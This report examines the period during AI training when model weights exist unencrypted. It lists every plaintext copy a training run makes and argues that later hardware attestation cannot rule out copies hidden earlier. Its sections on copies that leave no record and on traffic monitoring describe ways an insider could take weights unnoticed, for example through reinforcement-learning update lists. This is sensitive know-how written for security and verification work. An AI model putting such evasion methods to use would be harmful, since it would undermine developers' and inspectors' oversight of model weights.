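# Unencrypted model weights during training and the period before encryption begins

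## Model weights, encryption and the period before weights are locked to hardware

The weights of an AI model are the numbers that training produces. Anyone with the weights, a description of how to combine them, and suitable hardware can run the model. Security researchers and people who study how governments could check each other's AI programmes have therefore proposed hardware-locked weights, which a developer stores only in encrypted form, with the keys going only to approved chips that run approved code. Most such schemes begin with a finished or nearly finished model. By then the weights have usually spent months in plaintext (readable, unencrypted form) on the machines where the developer trained and tested the model.

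### How training produces weights

A neural network, the kind of program behind current AI models, consists of layers of small processing units. Each unit takes in numbers from the layer before, multiplies each of them by a weight, adds up the products and passes on a result. A weight is therefore the strength of one connection, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also defines it. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security firm Pattern Labs (since renamed Irregular) and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, puts the largest models of mid-2025 at between hundreds of billions and a few trillion parameters.

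Before training, software fills the weights with random numbers. The network's output is noise at this point, and a thief would gain nothing, since anyone can draw random numbers at home. Then a loop begins. The network processes a batch of examples, which for a language model means predicting the next word in many passages of text. The software scores the predictions with a single number, the loss, which is high when they are bad. Working backwards through the layers, it finds for each weight how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. This rate is the gradient, g. Finally the software shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

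new weight = old weight − η × g

Here η, the learning rate, is a small number that the developer chooses. A weight of 0.0310 with a gradient of 2 and a learning rate of 0.0001 becomes 0.0308. Real training software adds refinements, such as a running average of past gradients, but the loop stays the same. A large run repeats it many thousands of times, and the initially random weights gradually become a valuable model, with no single step responsible for the change.

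Pretraining, on a huge and varied body of data, is normally the longest stage. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Post-training then refines the resulting base model for particular uses. Developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until they are satisfied with the results, so staff run versions of the weights well before the final version exists.

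Running a model takes far less hardware than training it. In *The Closing Window*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett (2026) estimates that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 graphics processors (GPUs), while a cluster of a few GPUs can run it. The weights of the top open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive.

### Why the chip needs readable weights

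Encryption can protect data at rest, in transit and in use. Encrypting data at rest makes a stolen disk unreadable without the key, and encrypting data in transit protects it from someone who taps the cable between machines. Both are routine. Protecting data in use is harder because a processor needs the value of a weight to multiply an input by it. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda by authors from RAND, Irregular and other organisations, says that guarding a network's perimeter is not enough because the weights must be unencrypted somewhere inside it. Protecting weights in use is more demanding during training than during inference (running a trained model), because training repeatedly reads the weights and writes new ones.

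Homomorphic encryption offers a mathematical way round the problem. It lets a computer add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them, and whoever holds the key can then decrypt the result, but it is slow. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports putting an encrypted input of 128 tokens (word fragments) through a model with 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. This took 366.4 seconds on an NVIDIA H100, a data-centre GPU, faster than the 1,651.9 seconds an earlier method took on the same hardware. However, only the user's prompt was encrypted, and the server held the weights in plaintext throughout.

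Training with encrypted weights is even further off. In *GPU-Accelerated Non-Interactive Encrypted Neural Network Training with Batched Diagonal Packing*, Mihara (2026) trained a network this way to recognise handwritten digits. It had layers of 196, 32 and 16 units, and fewer than 7,000 weights. Ten passes over 4,800 small images took 2,967 seconds, about 49 minutes, on one GPU. The method worked, with an accuracy of 90.35% against 90.41% for an equivalent unencrypted network. But a frontier model has more than ten million times as many weights and trains on vastly more data. *Towards Deep Encrypted Training* (2026), a paper on encrypted inference, describes the encrypted training of deep networks as largely unexplored.

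Encrypted training faces another obstacle besides speed. In Mihara's design, one trusted key owner encrypts the initial model and decrypts the trained one. This hides the weights from whoever runs the server but not from the key owner, who for a frontier model would presumably be the developer.

### Enclaves, attestation and key release

Practical schemes let the chip read the weights and try to prevent anyone else from doing so. An enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a hardware-isolated area of a computer whose contents the machine's operator should not be able to read. The hardware blocks even the operating system from accessing the enclave's memory and disables the debugging tools that would let an administrator pause a program and inspect it. Large models run on GPUs, so the protection must cover them too. A GPU with native support, such as the H100, receives encrypted weights,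 decrypts them itself and keeps the decrypted values in its own private memory. However, NVIDIA's own *Trust & Threat Model* excludes physical attacks and side channels (leaks through such things as timing or power use) from what the technology protects against.

Attestation lets outsiders check what software is running on a machine they cannot inspect. As the system starts, the hardware computes hashes of the boot process, the operating system and the program. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the content changes at all. The hardware signs these hashes, and anyone who has the approved program's hash can check for a match. The result can be trusted only if the signing key can be. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that the chain of trust on the H100 starts from keys that the manufacturer fuses into the GPU. It also rates attestation on AI chips as needing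 further research before regulators or treaty bodies could rely on it. A matching hash identifies the program but doesn't show whether it leaks weights. To establish that it doesn't, somebody has to read the source code and confirm that the running program was built from it.

With key release, the encrypted weights stay in ordinary storage while a separate key management service holds the key. In the reference design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the enclave opens a secure channel to that service and sends an attestation that includes a temporary public key. The service checks the attestation's signature and measurements. If they pass, it encrypts the weights' key with the enclave's public key and sends it back, and only that enclave can unwrap it and decrypt the weights. Access then depends on satisfying a policy instead of knowing a secret, which helps, but anyone who can edit the policy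 can get the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an attacker who takes over an administrator's cloud account and simply edits the policy to grant himself decryption rights. One remedy is to have the enclave generate a key that never leaves it.

### Locked weights and the plaintext window

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a version of hardware locking in which each approved chip holds a private key and the developer encrypts the weights with the matching public keys, so a stolen file is useless on any other machine. According to the same work, an attacker who physically extracts a chip's private key would probably defeat the scheme, unless the chip is substantially hardened. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a tamper-proof enclosure and a supervising processor, which could stop weights from leaving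 a device unencrypted. Gekker and colleagues describe a purpose-built module that stores the weights and runs the model behind a minimal interface. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes encryption that starts earlier, called "model locking", in which the chips encrypt the weights during training and an oversight body controls the keys.

Ordinary training leaves a plaintext window, which lasts from the first useful weights until every legitimate copy is encrypted under keys that only approved hardware can use. The table follows Heron, an invented model whose developer trains it in the usual way and locks its weights to approved hardware at the end.

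| Date in 2026 | Stage | What happens to the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 12 January | Initialisation | Software fills them with random numbers. A copy would be worthless. |
| 12 January to 19 April | Pretraining | Each step changes them. Around 16 February they first become useful, and the plaintext window opens. |
| 20 April to 14 June | Post-training | The developer refines the base model and tries out variants. |
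| 15 June to 12 July | Final evaluation | Staff and outside testers run near-final versions. |
| 13 July | Locking | The developer encrypts the production copy under keys that only approved chips can use. |
| 24 July | Last backup | The developer encrypts or erases the last plaintext copy on its books. The window closes. |
| 3 August | Release | Customers start to use Heron, which now runs only on approved chips. |

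Heron's window lasts 158 days. It includes the eleven days after 13 July, when a plaintext backup that a thief could have used was still on a disk. A press release would probably give 13 July as the day the model became secure. The opening date is less certain than the closing date because it depends on what counts as "useful", and reasonable people could put it weeks earlier or later. During the window, plaintext weights are in the memory of the training chips, in checkpoints (saved states from which a run can resume) and in whatever the evaluators load.

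Smaller models take less time to train. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports about 23 days of pretraining on up to 512 GPUs, 20 hours of training on long texts, 7 days of a middle training stage and around 10 days of post-training, or about six weeks if the stages ran back to back. That is still ample time to copy the weights, since a terabyte takes a little over two hours to transfer over an ordinary one-gigabit-per-second connection.

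### Where the confidential-inference design stops

The paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic covers a model's confidentiality only during inference, so even this careful design starts only once the weights are locked to hardware. The paper excludes training, fine-tuning and other procedures in the model's life, but warns that insecure backups of the weights "may defeat their confidentiality". It later states that if the last training steps take place outside an enclave, unencrypted weights exist outside an enclave before the locking, for example in the model owner's storage.

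Pattern Labs and Anthropic name two ways to protect model weights before they are encrypted. The developer can harden the training servers as much as possible and destroy the plaintext weights once the encrypted version is in place. Alternatively, it can train and finish the model inside an enclave and encrypt the weights from there, a design that Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave to others.

They also suggest that the owner of a model with dangerous capabilities may want its weights kept confidential well before inference, from the start of pretraining, so that even the owner has no direct access to them. This applies to models that need SL4 or SL5, the top two levels on RAND's five-level security scale. Irregular explains that these levels are for defence against highly sophisticated attackers, including nation-states. The suggestion is striking from a frontier developer, because developers'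 own staff normally work freely with weights. A year later, Gekker and colleagues found that work on confidential computing, which processes data inside attested enclaves, still concentrated on inference, although training pipelines hold equally sensitive material, including checkpoints that represent months of computation.

### Thief, insider, developer

How much the plaintext window matters depends on who might want a copy. An outside thief, such as a criminal group or a foreign intelligence service, has to break in. The developer is trying to prevent this and can keep fewer plaintext copies, keep them for less time, and secure them better, each of which lowers the risk.

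Firewalls do little against an insider whose job includes loading checkpoints. The insider may be an employee with a grudge or someone a foreign intelligence service has recruited. Keeping the weights unreadable to staff from the start would protect them much better, which is one attraction of encrypting them from inception.

Another possible adversary is the developer itself, or the government above it, hiding a copy from an inspector, an outside party who checks claims about copies. This adversary runs the machines, writes the training code, keeps the logs and employs the witnesses. Barnett points out that a developer might try to extract weights from secure hardware and would find it much easier than an outsider would. The usual trust arrangements offer little help because they are designed to protect the model's owner. In NVIDIA's trust model, the model provider defines the approved workload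 and the conditions for releasing the keys, and NVIDIA lists a malicious software image from the model provider among the threats the technology does not protect against. This is sensible when a company wants to keep its weights from a cloud host, but under an agreement between states the company itself is the party suspected of hiding copies.

If two governments agree that a certain model may run only on registered chips in monitored data centres, a single hidden terabyte-sized copy undoes the agreement, because a few unregistered GPUs are enough to run it. Security against theft, by contrast, is a matter of degree, and halving the number of exposed copies still helps. As Barnett argues, an honest government could find it infeasible to prove to other states that all copies are gone, even when they are, and weights may have left before any surveillance began. Inspections that begin when the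 weights are locked to hardware miss the whole period in which they were unencrypted.

Barnett argues that governments should prevent the training of catastrophically dangerous models, because containing them afterwards is much harder. Much of the argument's strength comes from how developers train today, with copies of the weights spread across many chips. Training inside enclaves from the first step would remove many of those plaintext copies, but the enclaves would still be in the developer's own buildings.

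## Listing every unencrypted copy a training run makes

A training run constantly copies its weights, mostly for sensible reasons. Thousands of chips have to share the work. Some of them fail every day, so the developer needs saved versions to go back to. The people building the model also want to test it long before it is finished. In 2025 and 2026, engineers at several companies described their systems, often with sizes and timings, and their accounts let us follow the copies through a run in order. The engineers were mostly writing about speed and reliability, so they said little about who can read the copies.

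### In the memory of the training chips

A trillion weights at 16 bits (two bytes) each take up 2 TB. NVIDIA's B200, a data-centre GPU, has 192 GB of memory, so a single chip cannot hold a model of that size. The developer splits it into shards, one per chip, and the chips pass intermediate results to each other. A full set of shards makes up one copy of the model. Developers often train several copies, called data-parallel replicas, side by side on different examples and average their gradients after every step, which keeps the copies identical. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), an analysis of the run that produced the language model Solar Open, describes 60 machines with eight B200s each. Every ten machines held one copy, so GPU memory held six copies at any moment.

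The chips' memory also holds data that only training needs. Single updates are often too small to register at 16 bits, so training software keeps a second, 32-bit set of master weights and applies the updates to that. Adam, a very common optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into updates), stores two running averages for every weight as well, at four bytes each. The total is

2 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 14 bytes per weight

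or 14 TB for a trillion weights. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) leaves out the 16-bit set and so arrives at 12 bytes, or 840 GB for a model with 70 billion weights. Someone who only wants to run the model can throw away everything except the first two bytes.

Each step overwrites the previous version of the weights, so a particular version lasts seconds or minutes, but some version is in memory throughout the run. The training program can read it, and so can an administrator of the machine, by changing that program or attaching a debugger to it. Other hardware may have access too. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, point out that NVIDIA lets third-party devices read GPU memory directly, though its confidential-computing mode currently blocks this. Large clusters also have a management network, through which staff can remotely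 restart servers and replace their low-level software. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) warns that a break-in there can spread across the whole cluster.

### In host memory

Every server also has ordinary main memory attached to its CPU, called host memory. Training runs sometimes keep weights there because the GPUs have no room for them. In *FlashNext-RL*, Yao and He (2026) trained a Qwen model with 125 billion main parameters on a single eight-GPU machine and kept about 1.4 TiB (1.5 TB) of training state in its host memory throughout, including the 32-bit weights. An administrator of that server had access to the whole model, and could have stolen it without collecting shards from dozens of machines.

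Checkpoints also pass through host memory, because copying data there is much faster than writing it to storage. In the Solar Open run, each machine set aside a staging buffer at the start and reused it for every save. Each save presumably stayed in the buffer until the next one overwrote it, more than two hours later. The operating system makes more copies, because it keeps recently read files in spare memory (the page cache) in case a program reads them again. *From Detection to Recovery* found signs that restarted jobs were reading data an earlier session had left there. Some of that was probably training text, but checkpoint shards go through the same cache and can remain there after the job that loaded them ends.

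### Checkpoints

Most of the copies on disk are checkpoints. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers the training of a 501-billion-parameter model from the company Reflection. In 21.9 days of pretraining on 6,144 GPUs, the run recovered from its latest checkpoint 103 times, or nearly five times a day. *DataStates-LLM* (Maurya, Rafique and colleagues, 2026) lists other uses for checkpoints: pausing and resuming a run, investigating why training went wrong, and explaining how a model evolved. These uses give staff a reason to keep checkpoints that will never be needed for recovery.

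Between two training steps, Beam's system lists the data to save in a checkpoint and starts copying it from each GPU to the host memory beside it. Training continues meanwhile, but a lock stops the optimiser from changing any weights until the copying is done, so that the checkpoint doesn't mix two versions. A separate program then writes the data to storage. Reflection made this program independent of the training job so that a checkpoint already in host memory still reaches the disk if the job crashes, but this also means that killing the job doesn't stop the copy.

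The table shows what some recent runs saved. The last row is for a small model trained on a single machine, described in *Agaram 2.5B* (2026).

| Run | Size of one checkpoint | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Beam, pretraining | 7.7 TB | every 250 steps |
| Beam, reinforcement learning | 14.5 TB | every 2 steps |
| Solar Open, pretraining | 1.3 TB | every 2.2 hours (median) |
| Yao and He's Qwen run | 0.92 TB | every 15 steps, or about 5.6 hours |
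| Agaram 2.5B | 0.033 TB | copied to another computer about every 2 hours |

Beam's pretraining checkpoints use about 15 bytes per weight, close to the 14 calculated above. Yao and He's use fewer because their optimiser, Muon, keeps one running average for most weights instead of Adam's two.

Saving too often wastes time, and saving too rarely means losing more work in a crash. *From Detection to Recovery* uses a standard formula for the best interval:

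T = √(2 × δ × M)

Here δ is how long a save takes and M is the average time between failures. With saves of 18 seconds and a failure every 56.2 hours, T is about 45 minutes, a third of the interval the Solar Open team used in pretraining. Faster saves make more copies worthwhile. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports saves that held up training for 0.01 to 0.04 seconds. At 0.02 seconds and Solar Open's failure rate, the formula gives an interval of 90 seconds between checkpoints.

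ByteDance keeps checkpoints in memory, and in its tests it saved one after every step. Each machine copies its shard into its own host memory and sends a second copy to a partner machine when the network has spare capacity. The partner is outside the group of machines it works with most closely, so the backup survives if the system removes that whole group from the job. The design also uses solid-state drives as a further storage layer. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar design with three levels. A machine's own memory and its neighbours' memory hold frequent records of what has changed, and remote storage holds occasional full checkpoints. In designs like these, a shard is in several places at once before it reaches the storage system that a security team would think to guard.

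Checkpoints also accumulate on the storage system. Solar Open's training run saved 523 checkpoints over 55 days, totalling about 680 TB, and they were the main reason the cluster's storage use grew from 450 to 963 TB. That growth is less than 680 TB, so some data was evidently deleted, but most of the checkpoints seem to have stayed. Upstage, which developed the model, ran the cluster with SK Telecom, the software firm Lablup, NVIDIA, and the storage supplier VAST Data. Staff at several of these companies presumably had administrator rights on systems that the checkpoints passed through.

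### Backups, crash dumps and old disks

A careful team keeps a second copy of its checkpoints somewhere else. The Agaram run, which lasted about six days on a rented eight-GPU machine, is a small example. About every two hours, a program on another computer copied the newest checkpoint. A second program archived a copy to a local disk every 10,000 steps, and the team evaluated converted checkpoints on its own computers during training. The rented machine shut down permanently once the final checkpoint was safely stored elsewhere, but the plaintext copies the team had made to keep still existed. A backup of this kind kept Heron's window open for eleven extra days.

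Crash dumps are easier to forget. When a program fails, the operating system can write the contents of its memory to disk for debugging. In Yao and He's run, each of the eight training processes held 58.9 GiB of 32-bit weights in host memory, about an eighth of the total, and a full dump of one process would have copied all 58.9 GiB to disk. Many operators turn full dumps off because they are so large, but an engineer trying to find a persistent bug may well turn them back on. The files then stay in a debugging folder that nobody thinks of as containing part of a model.

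When a broken machine is removed from a training run, any checkpoint on its internal drive leaves with it. Yao and He wrote their full checkpoints to a drive inside the training machine because it was fast, and accepted that they would lose the checkpoint if somebody replaced the machine. The drive would still contain the checkpoint until somebody erased or destroyed it, unlike memory, which loses its contents soon after the power goes off. Replacements are common in big runs. In a three-month ByteDance job, 143 incidents ended with the system removing one or more machines and restarting. Repairs on Beam's cluster ranged from a reboot to handing the machine over to the vendor.

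### Encryption at rest and its keys

Much of this storage already encrypts its contents. The large cloud providers encrypt stored files by default, many drives encrypt data in hardware, and backup software usually offers encryption. This works well for old disks, since destroying the key is as good as wiping the drive.

Storage encryption does little to protect against people who have access for their work, because the storage system decrypts a file for any account with permission to read it. Training runs depend on this automatic decryption. In Beam's reinforcement learning, software resolved 89 of 99 recorded failures automatically, and a restart in the middle of the night can't wait for someone to type a password. The job instead authenticates to the cloud without a person involved. Beam's credentials once expired during a run and crashed it, and incidents like that tempt engineers to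 loosen access controls.

Administrators can therefore reach the plaintext in several ways. Whoever manages the jobs' identities can create another identity. Whoever manages the key can add a name to its policy, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an attacker doing. An administrator of a training machine can open the files directly, because they appear as ordinary files on that machine. Encrypting each checkpoint inside an enclave, under a key that never leaves approved enclaves, would remove this access, but ordinary training doesn't do that. The Foundation for American Innovation found that existing security standards do not adequately cover access to checkpoints, and it recommends treating checkpoint storage as a high-privilege system.

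### Copies for reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning, now a large part of post-training, adds many more copies. The model attempts tasks, software scores the attempts, and training shifts the weights towards whatever scored well. The attempts, called rollouts, are ordinary inference and take up most of the time. *NeMo-DCR* (2026) cites measurements of steps lasting up to 3.9 hours for Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model. Rollouts took 87% of that time, training 10%, and sending out the new weights 3%, or about seven minutes.

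Developers can alternate between rollouts and training on the same GPUs or, as *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) describes, use separate GPUs for each. Separate GPUs can all stay busy, but each set needs its own copy of the weights. Beam's system had up to 1,920 GPUs for training and 8,576 for inference, so most of the GPUs holding the model were running inference. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) also describes a fleet of inference replicas, each with the full weights.

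After a training step, the weights on all those machines are out of date and have to be updated, a process called weight synchronisation. The trainer and the inference machines usually split the model differently, so the software has to rearrange every weight during the transfer (*WeightBridge*, 2026). In the pipeline described in *Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline for Multi-Instance Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the trainer exports a snapshot, a converter puts it into the layout that the inference machines expect, and each machine loads the result when it finishes its current batch. One update therefore produces a snapshot and a converted snapshot in addition to the loaded copies. Inference machines can also wait for new weights before starting more rollouts, which keeps the data fresh but leaves expensive hardware idle.

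After each training step, which took roughly 22 minutes, Yao and He sent about 260 GB of weights to six inference engines spread over 24 GPUs. Each transfer took 15 to 18 seconds, most of it spent collecting, converting and loading the weights rather than sending them over the network. They transferred one layer at a time because a machine that receives everything at once can run out of memory. For the same reason, they stopped assembling the whole 16-bit model in one process's host memory when exporting a checkpoint. Both changes also leave fewer complete copies of the weights.

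Other developers have optimised for speed. *fabric-lib* (Licker, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at the AI company Perplexity that moves a trillion-parameter model from 256 training GPUs to 128 inference GPUs in 1.2 to 1.3 seconds, compared with 10 to 100 seconds for earlier systems. Each training GPU writes directly into the memory of the inference GPUs without notifying the software on the receiving machines. Beam's inference servers fetch weights from the trainer's memory and then pass them to each other, so an inference server is also a source of weights.

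A training run can also send only the weights that have changed. *SparseRL-Sync* reports that this makes updates 32 to 54 times smaller, and up to about 100 times smaller after compression, with no loss of accuracy. For a 2 TB model, an update might be as small as 20 GB. An update is useless to a thief by itself, but a thief who already has one full copy could use these updates to keep it current, and they are much easier to smuggle out than another 2 TB copy.

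### Exports, evaluations and outside testers

Developers make models cheaper to run by storing their weights with fewer bits, a form of compression called quantisation. Beam's weights take up about 1,003 GB at 16 bits, 503 GB in the 8-bit version and 294 GB in a version that stores most of them at 4 bits. The 4-bit conversion took around six hours on one machine with eight GPUs, and the result had the same most likely next token as the original 96.8% of the time. Reflection publishes Beam's weights, so a thief has nothing to gain by stealing them, but the same conversion works on secret models and would give a thief almost the same model in less than a third of the space.

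Internal evaluation needs working copies throughout training. Yao and He export about 225 GB of 16-bit weights with each full checkpoint, for serving and evaluation. Post-training can also produce several whole models. Reflection trained one version of Beam for agentic tasks and another for safety and alignment, then used both as teachers for a merged model. Servers had to run both teachers while the merged model trained. An inventory that lists only the final release would omit the two teachers, which are capable models themselves.

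It can also be hard to tell when an evaluation copy is gone. LMSYS's *Fast Engine Recovery* describes an addition to SGLang, a widely used inference engine. Reading a trillion-parameter model from disk took about eight minutes, so a background process now keeps the weights in GPU memory when the engine crashes or restarts. Several engines can share that copy, and the memory is freed only after the background process and all the engines stop. The weights can therefore stay loaded long after an evaluation ends, with another copy on the machine's own drive. Security hardening is still on the project's to-do list.

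Interpretability researchers often need to read a model's internal activity and sometimes to edit its weights, which is easiest with a copy on a machine they control. Most other staff could work without their own copy. RAND (2024) found that most uses of a model do not require free read access to all of its weights, and that interfaces designed to resist copying could protect the weights.

Outside testers can query a model on the developer's machines or receive a copy. Two outside firms, Gray Swan and Irregular, tested Beam before its release. Querying leaves the weights where they are, but once a copy is handed over, another organisation controls who administers it, how it is backed up and how old disks are disposed of. RAND counts one, or arguably two, leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time, citing reports about Meta in 2023 and Mistral in 2024. Both developers had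 already given copies to outsiders. Meta had distributed its model to approved researchers, and Mistral's chief executive said an employee of a customer with early access had posted a quantised version.

### The arithmetic for a trillion parameters

Suppose a developer trains a model with a trillion weights for 60 days and saves a full checkpoint every hour.

24 × 60 = 1,440 checkpoints

1,440 × 14 TB = 20,160 TB, or about 20 PB

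That is nine times the capacity of the storage system in the Solar Open run, so the developer would almost certainly delete some. Under a simple pruning rule, the developer keeps every checkpoint from the last 24 hours and one per day from before that. At the end of the run, 83 checkpoints remain (24 hourly and 59 daily), which take up 1,162 TB. The developer has deleted the other 1,357, but each was on disk for about a day, long enough to copy its 2 TB of weights five times over a one-gigabit connection.

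The developer could save more space by keeping only the 16-bit weights of the 59 daily checkpoints, which would reduce storage to 454 TB. That would still leave 83 usable models on disk, though the earliest may not be worth much.

One hundred inference replicas at 16 bits add another 200 TB. That is much less than the 1,162 TB of full checkpoints, but the replicas outnumber the copies on disk. If the last 20 days of the run are reinforcement learning with an update every three hours, there are 160 updates, and the replicas load a total of 16,000 copies, none of which needs to be written to disk.

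### The inventory

The sizes in the table are for the same trillion-parameter model. The lifetimes are typical values, and practice varies between developers.

| Copy | Size | Lifetime | Who can read it | Record left behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training GPUs | 2 TB of 16-bit weights per data-parallel replica, plus 12 TB of training state | One step per version; some version throughout the run | Training program, machine administrators, some attached devices | Job logs, but nothing about individual reads |
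| Host memory (staging, page cache) | Up to 14 TB across all machines | Until something overwrites it, often hours | Machine administrators | Usually none |
| In-memory checkpoints and partners' backups | 14 TB or more | One step to a few hours | Administrators of either machine | Checkpointing logs |
| Stored checkpoints | 14 TB each | A day to several years | Training staff, storage and cloud administrators | File listings, storage logs, bursts of traffic |
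| Backups and archives | 2 to 14 TB each | Months to years | Backup operators and the staff above | Backup catalogue |
| Crash dumps | Up to hundreds of GB per process | Until someone tidies up | Engineers, machine administrators | The file itself |
| Reinforcement-learning replicas | 1 to 2 TB each | Minutes to hours per version | Inference staff, machine administrators | Version numbers, list of machines |
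| Quantised exports | About 0.6 to 1 TB | As long as anyone wants them | Evaluation and product staff | File listings |
| Evaluation and interpretability copies | 0.6 to 2 TB each | Days to months | Researchers, machine administrators | Download and job logs |
| Outside testers' copies | 0.6 to 2 TB each | Length of the contract, or longer | Testers and their administrators | Contract, transfer log |
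| Retired disks | Anything from a shard to a full checkpoint | Until erased or destroyed | Repair firms, recyclers, anyone who buys the disk | Equipment register, destruction certificate |

### Copies that leave no record

Even if the logs are accurate and complete, as the last column assumes, some copies leave almost no evidence. Computers don't normally log reads of their own memory, so an administrator who copies a staging buffer leaves little more than a record of an ordinary login. With Perplexity's transfer method, the receiving machine takes no part in the transfer and so has nothing to log. The evidence is at the sending end, where a controller program works out in advance which GPU sends which weights to which other GPU. Stored checkpoints leave better records of their creation than of their use. Unless the storage system logs every read, there is no record of whether someone copied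 a checkpoint before the pruning rule deleted it.

Monitoring traffic volume would catch some copying. *From Detection to Recovery* automatically identified all 523 of its checkpoints from bursts of writing to the storage system. However, its threshold for a save was 20 GB per second across the cluster, and a thief using a one-gigabit connection would move only 0.125 GB per second, 1/160 of that rate. A monitor designed to detect theft could look for slower flows, but the Foundation for American Innovation cautions that ordinary monitoring tools may not be able to handle the traffic inside a training cluster.

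The developer's own staff can add a machine to the list of 100 that receive reinforcement-learning updates, which is easier than copying files. The added machine automatically receives every new version of the model through the normal channel, and staff can save them to disk at any time. Taking the machine off the list afterwards removes the most obvious trace.

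## Why encrypting weights later says nothing about earlier copies

Suppose that on 10 June, late in post-training, one of Heron's engineers adds a machine to the list, saves that day's weights to a portable drive and takes the machine off again. A month later, the developer locks Heron to approved hardware, with strong keys, audited code and a valid attestation from every enclave. The model on the drive still works. The attestations would be the same if the drive had never existed, so an inspector who studies them cannot tell that the copy was made.

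### Two histories, one attestation

Encrypting one copy of the weights doesn't change any other copy. The software reads the plaintext, scrambles it with a key and writes the result to a new file. The plaintext usually stays on the disk until somebody erases it. Staff can then encrypt or erase every copy in their inventory, but they will miss any copy that isn't listed there, such as one on an engineer's drive.

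A copy of the weights made before encryption is complete and works without the original. It doesn't depend on a service the developer controls, unlike a subscription, which ends when the company closes the account, or some licensed software, which won't start unless it can reach a licence server. An engineer who can copy the weights can generally also copy the code that runs them. After that he needs nothing from the developer, and the developer can't recall what he took.

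An attestation covers one machine from the time it starts up. Heron's attestations all come from enclaves that started on or after 13 July. The design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic assumes that an attacker may control everything outside the enclave, so the protection inside has to hold regardless of what is outside. This helps protect the copy inside, but it also means that the attestation would be just as valid if a hundred hidden copies existed elsewhere.

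Whether or not the engineer copies unencrypted weights to his drive on 10 June, training ends with the same weights, the developer encrypts the same file, and the same program starts on the same chips. The attestations are identical in both cases, apart from random values that change at every start, so no one can use them to tell whether he made a copy.

Inspectors who arrive late can account for chips more easily than for weights, because a chip is in only one place at a time and very few factories can make another. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes locating AI chips at some starting date, through declarations and physical inspections or by monitoring the factories, and then keeping them under watch. A late count of weights would have to cover every drive that anyone could have copied them to and carried out of the building.

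### The argument in numbers

Bayes' rule gives the effect of a piece of evidence on a belief. Let C stand for "a hidden copy exists" and E for the evidence:

P(C | E) = P(E | C) × P(C) / [P(E | C) × P(C) + P(E | not C) × P(not C)]

P(C), the prior, is how likely the inspector thought it was that a hidden copy existed before seeing the evidence. P(E | C) is the chance of seeing this evidence if there is a hidden copy, and P(E | not C) is the chance if there is none. The result, P(C | E), is how likely the inspector should think it is that a hidden copy exists after seeing the evidence.

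Suppose an inspector thinks there is a 20% chance that someone kept an unencrypted copy of the weights from before encryption began. The developer's enclaves produce a valid attestation 95% of the time and fail the rest of the time because of technical faults. These rates are the same whether or not such a copy exists, so a valid attestation should leave the inspector's estimate at 20%.

0.95 × 0.20 / (0.95 × 0.20 + 0.95 × 0.80) = 0.19 / 0.95 = 20%

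The 95% cancels out, as would any other figure that is the same in both cases, so neither a better attestation nor a thousand more attestations would change the result.

A search is different because its outcome depends on whether there is a copy to find. Suppose a search would find a hidden copy 60% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, then

0.40 × 0.20 / (0.40 × 0.20 + 1.00 × 0.80) = 0.08 / 0.88 ≈ 9%

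If 200 of 1,000 developers have a hidden copy and the search exposes 120 of them, 880 developers get a clean result. Of those 880, 80 still have a hidden copy, or one in eleven.

A detection rate of 60% is generous, because people who hide a copy can usually guess where an inspector will look, and a drive in a private safe leaves few traces in a data centre. With a detection rate of 10%, a clean search would only lower the 20% probability of a hidden copy to about 18%. The rate depends heavily on which records and buildings the inspector can access.

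The prior probability of a hidden copy is a matter of judgement, and governments will disagree about it. A friendly government might put it at 2% and a suspicious one at 50%. An attestation of the locked model would leave both estimates unchanged. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* defines verification mechanisms as processes or tools that give one party greater confidence that another is following the rules. By that definition, the attestation verifies how the developer is now running that model, but not that the developer has no other copy, because neither government has become more confident of that.

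### Does agreeing to lock show good faith?

The calculation leaves out the developer's decision to lock its weights, which might itself be evidence about whether a hidden copy exists. A developer without a hidden copy seems more likely to agree to lock its weights. If 90% of developers without a hidden copy would agree and only 70% of those with one would, then agreement lowers the probability of a hidden copy from 20% to about 16%.

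However, locking the weights burdens an honest developer more. Its researchers can no longer load the weights wherever they like, and every new use needs approved hardware and code. A developer with a spare copy avoids some of these restrictions and gets the same good publicity, so it might agree more readily. If the two figures are swapped, so that 90% of the hiders and 70% of the honest developers agree, agreement raises the probability of a hidden copy from 20% to about 24%.

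Which of these is closer to the truth probably varies by case. Where a treaty or regulator makes encryption compulsory, everyone complies, so the decision to encrypt carries no information about earlier copies. An offer that would risk exposing a cheat is more persuasive, such as letting inspectors interview staff in private or protecting employees who report violations. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes interviews and whistleblower programmes as likely to be effective, and employees can also remember what happened before encryption began.

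### The same rule for erasing disks

Data erasure specialists faced this problem long before anyone wanted to encrypt AI model weights. Cryptographic erase wipes an encrypted drive by destroying its key, typically in a fraction of a second, but it works only if all the sensitive data on the drive was encrypted from the start.

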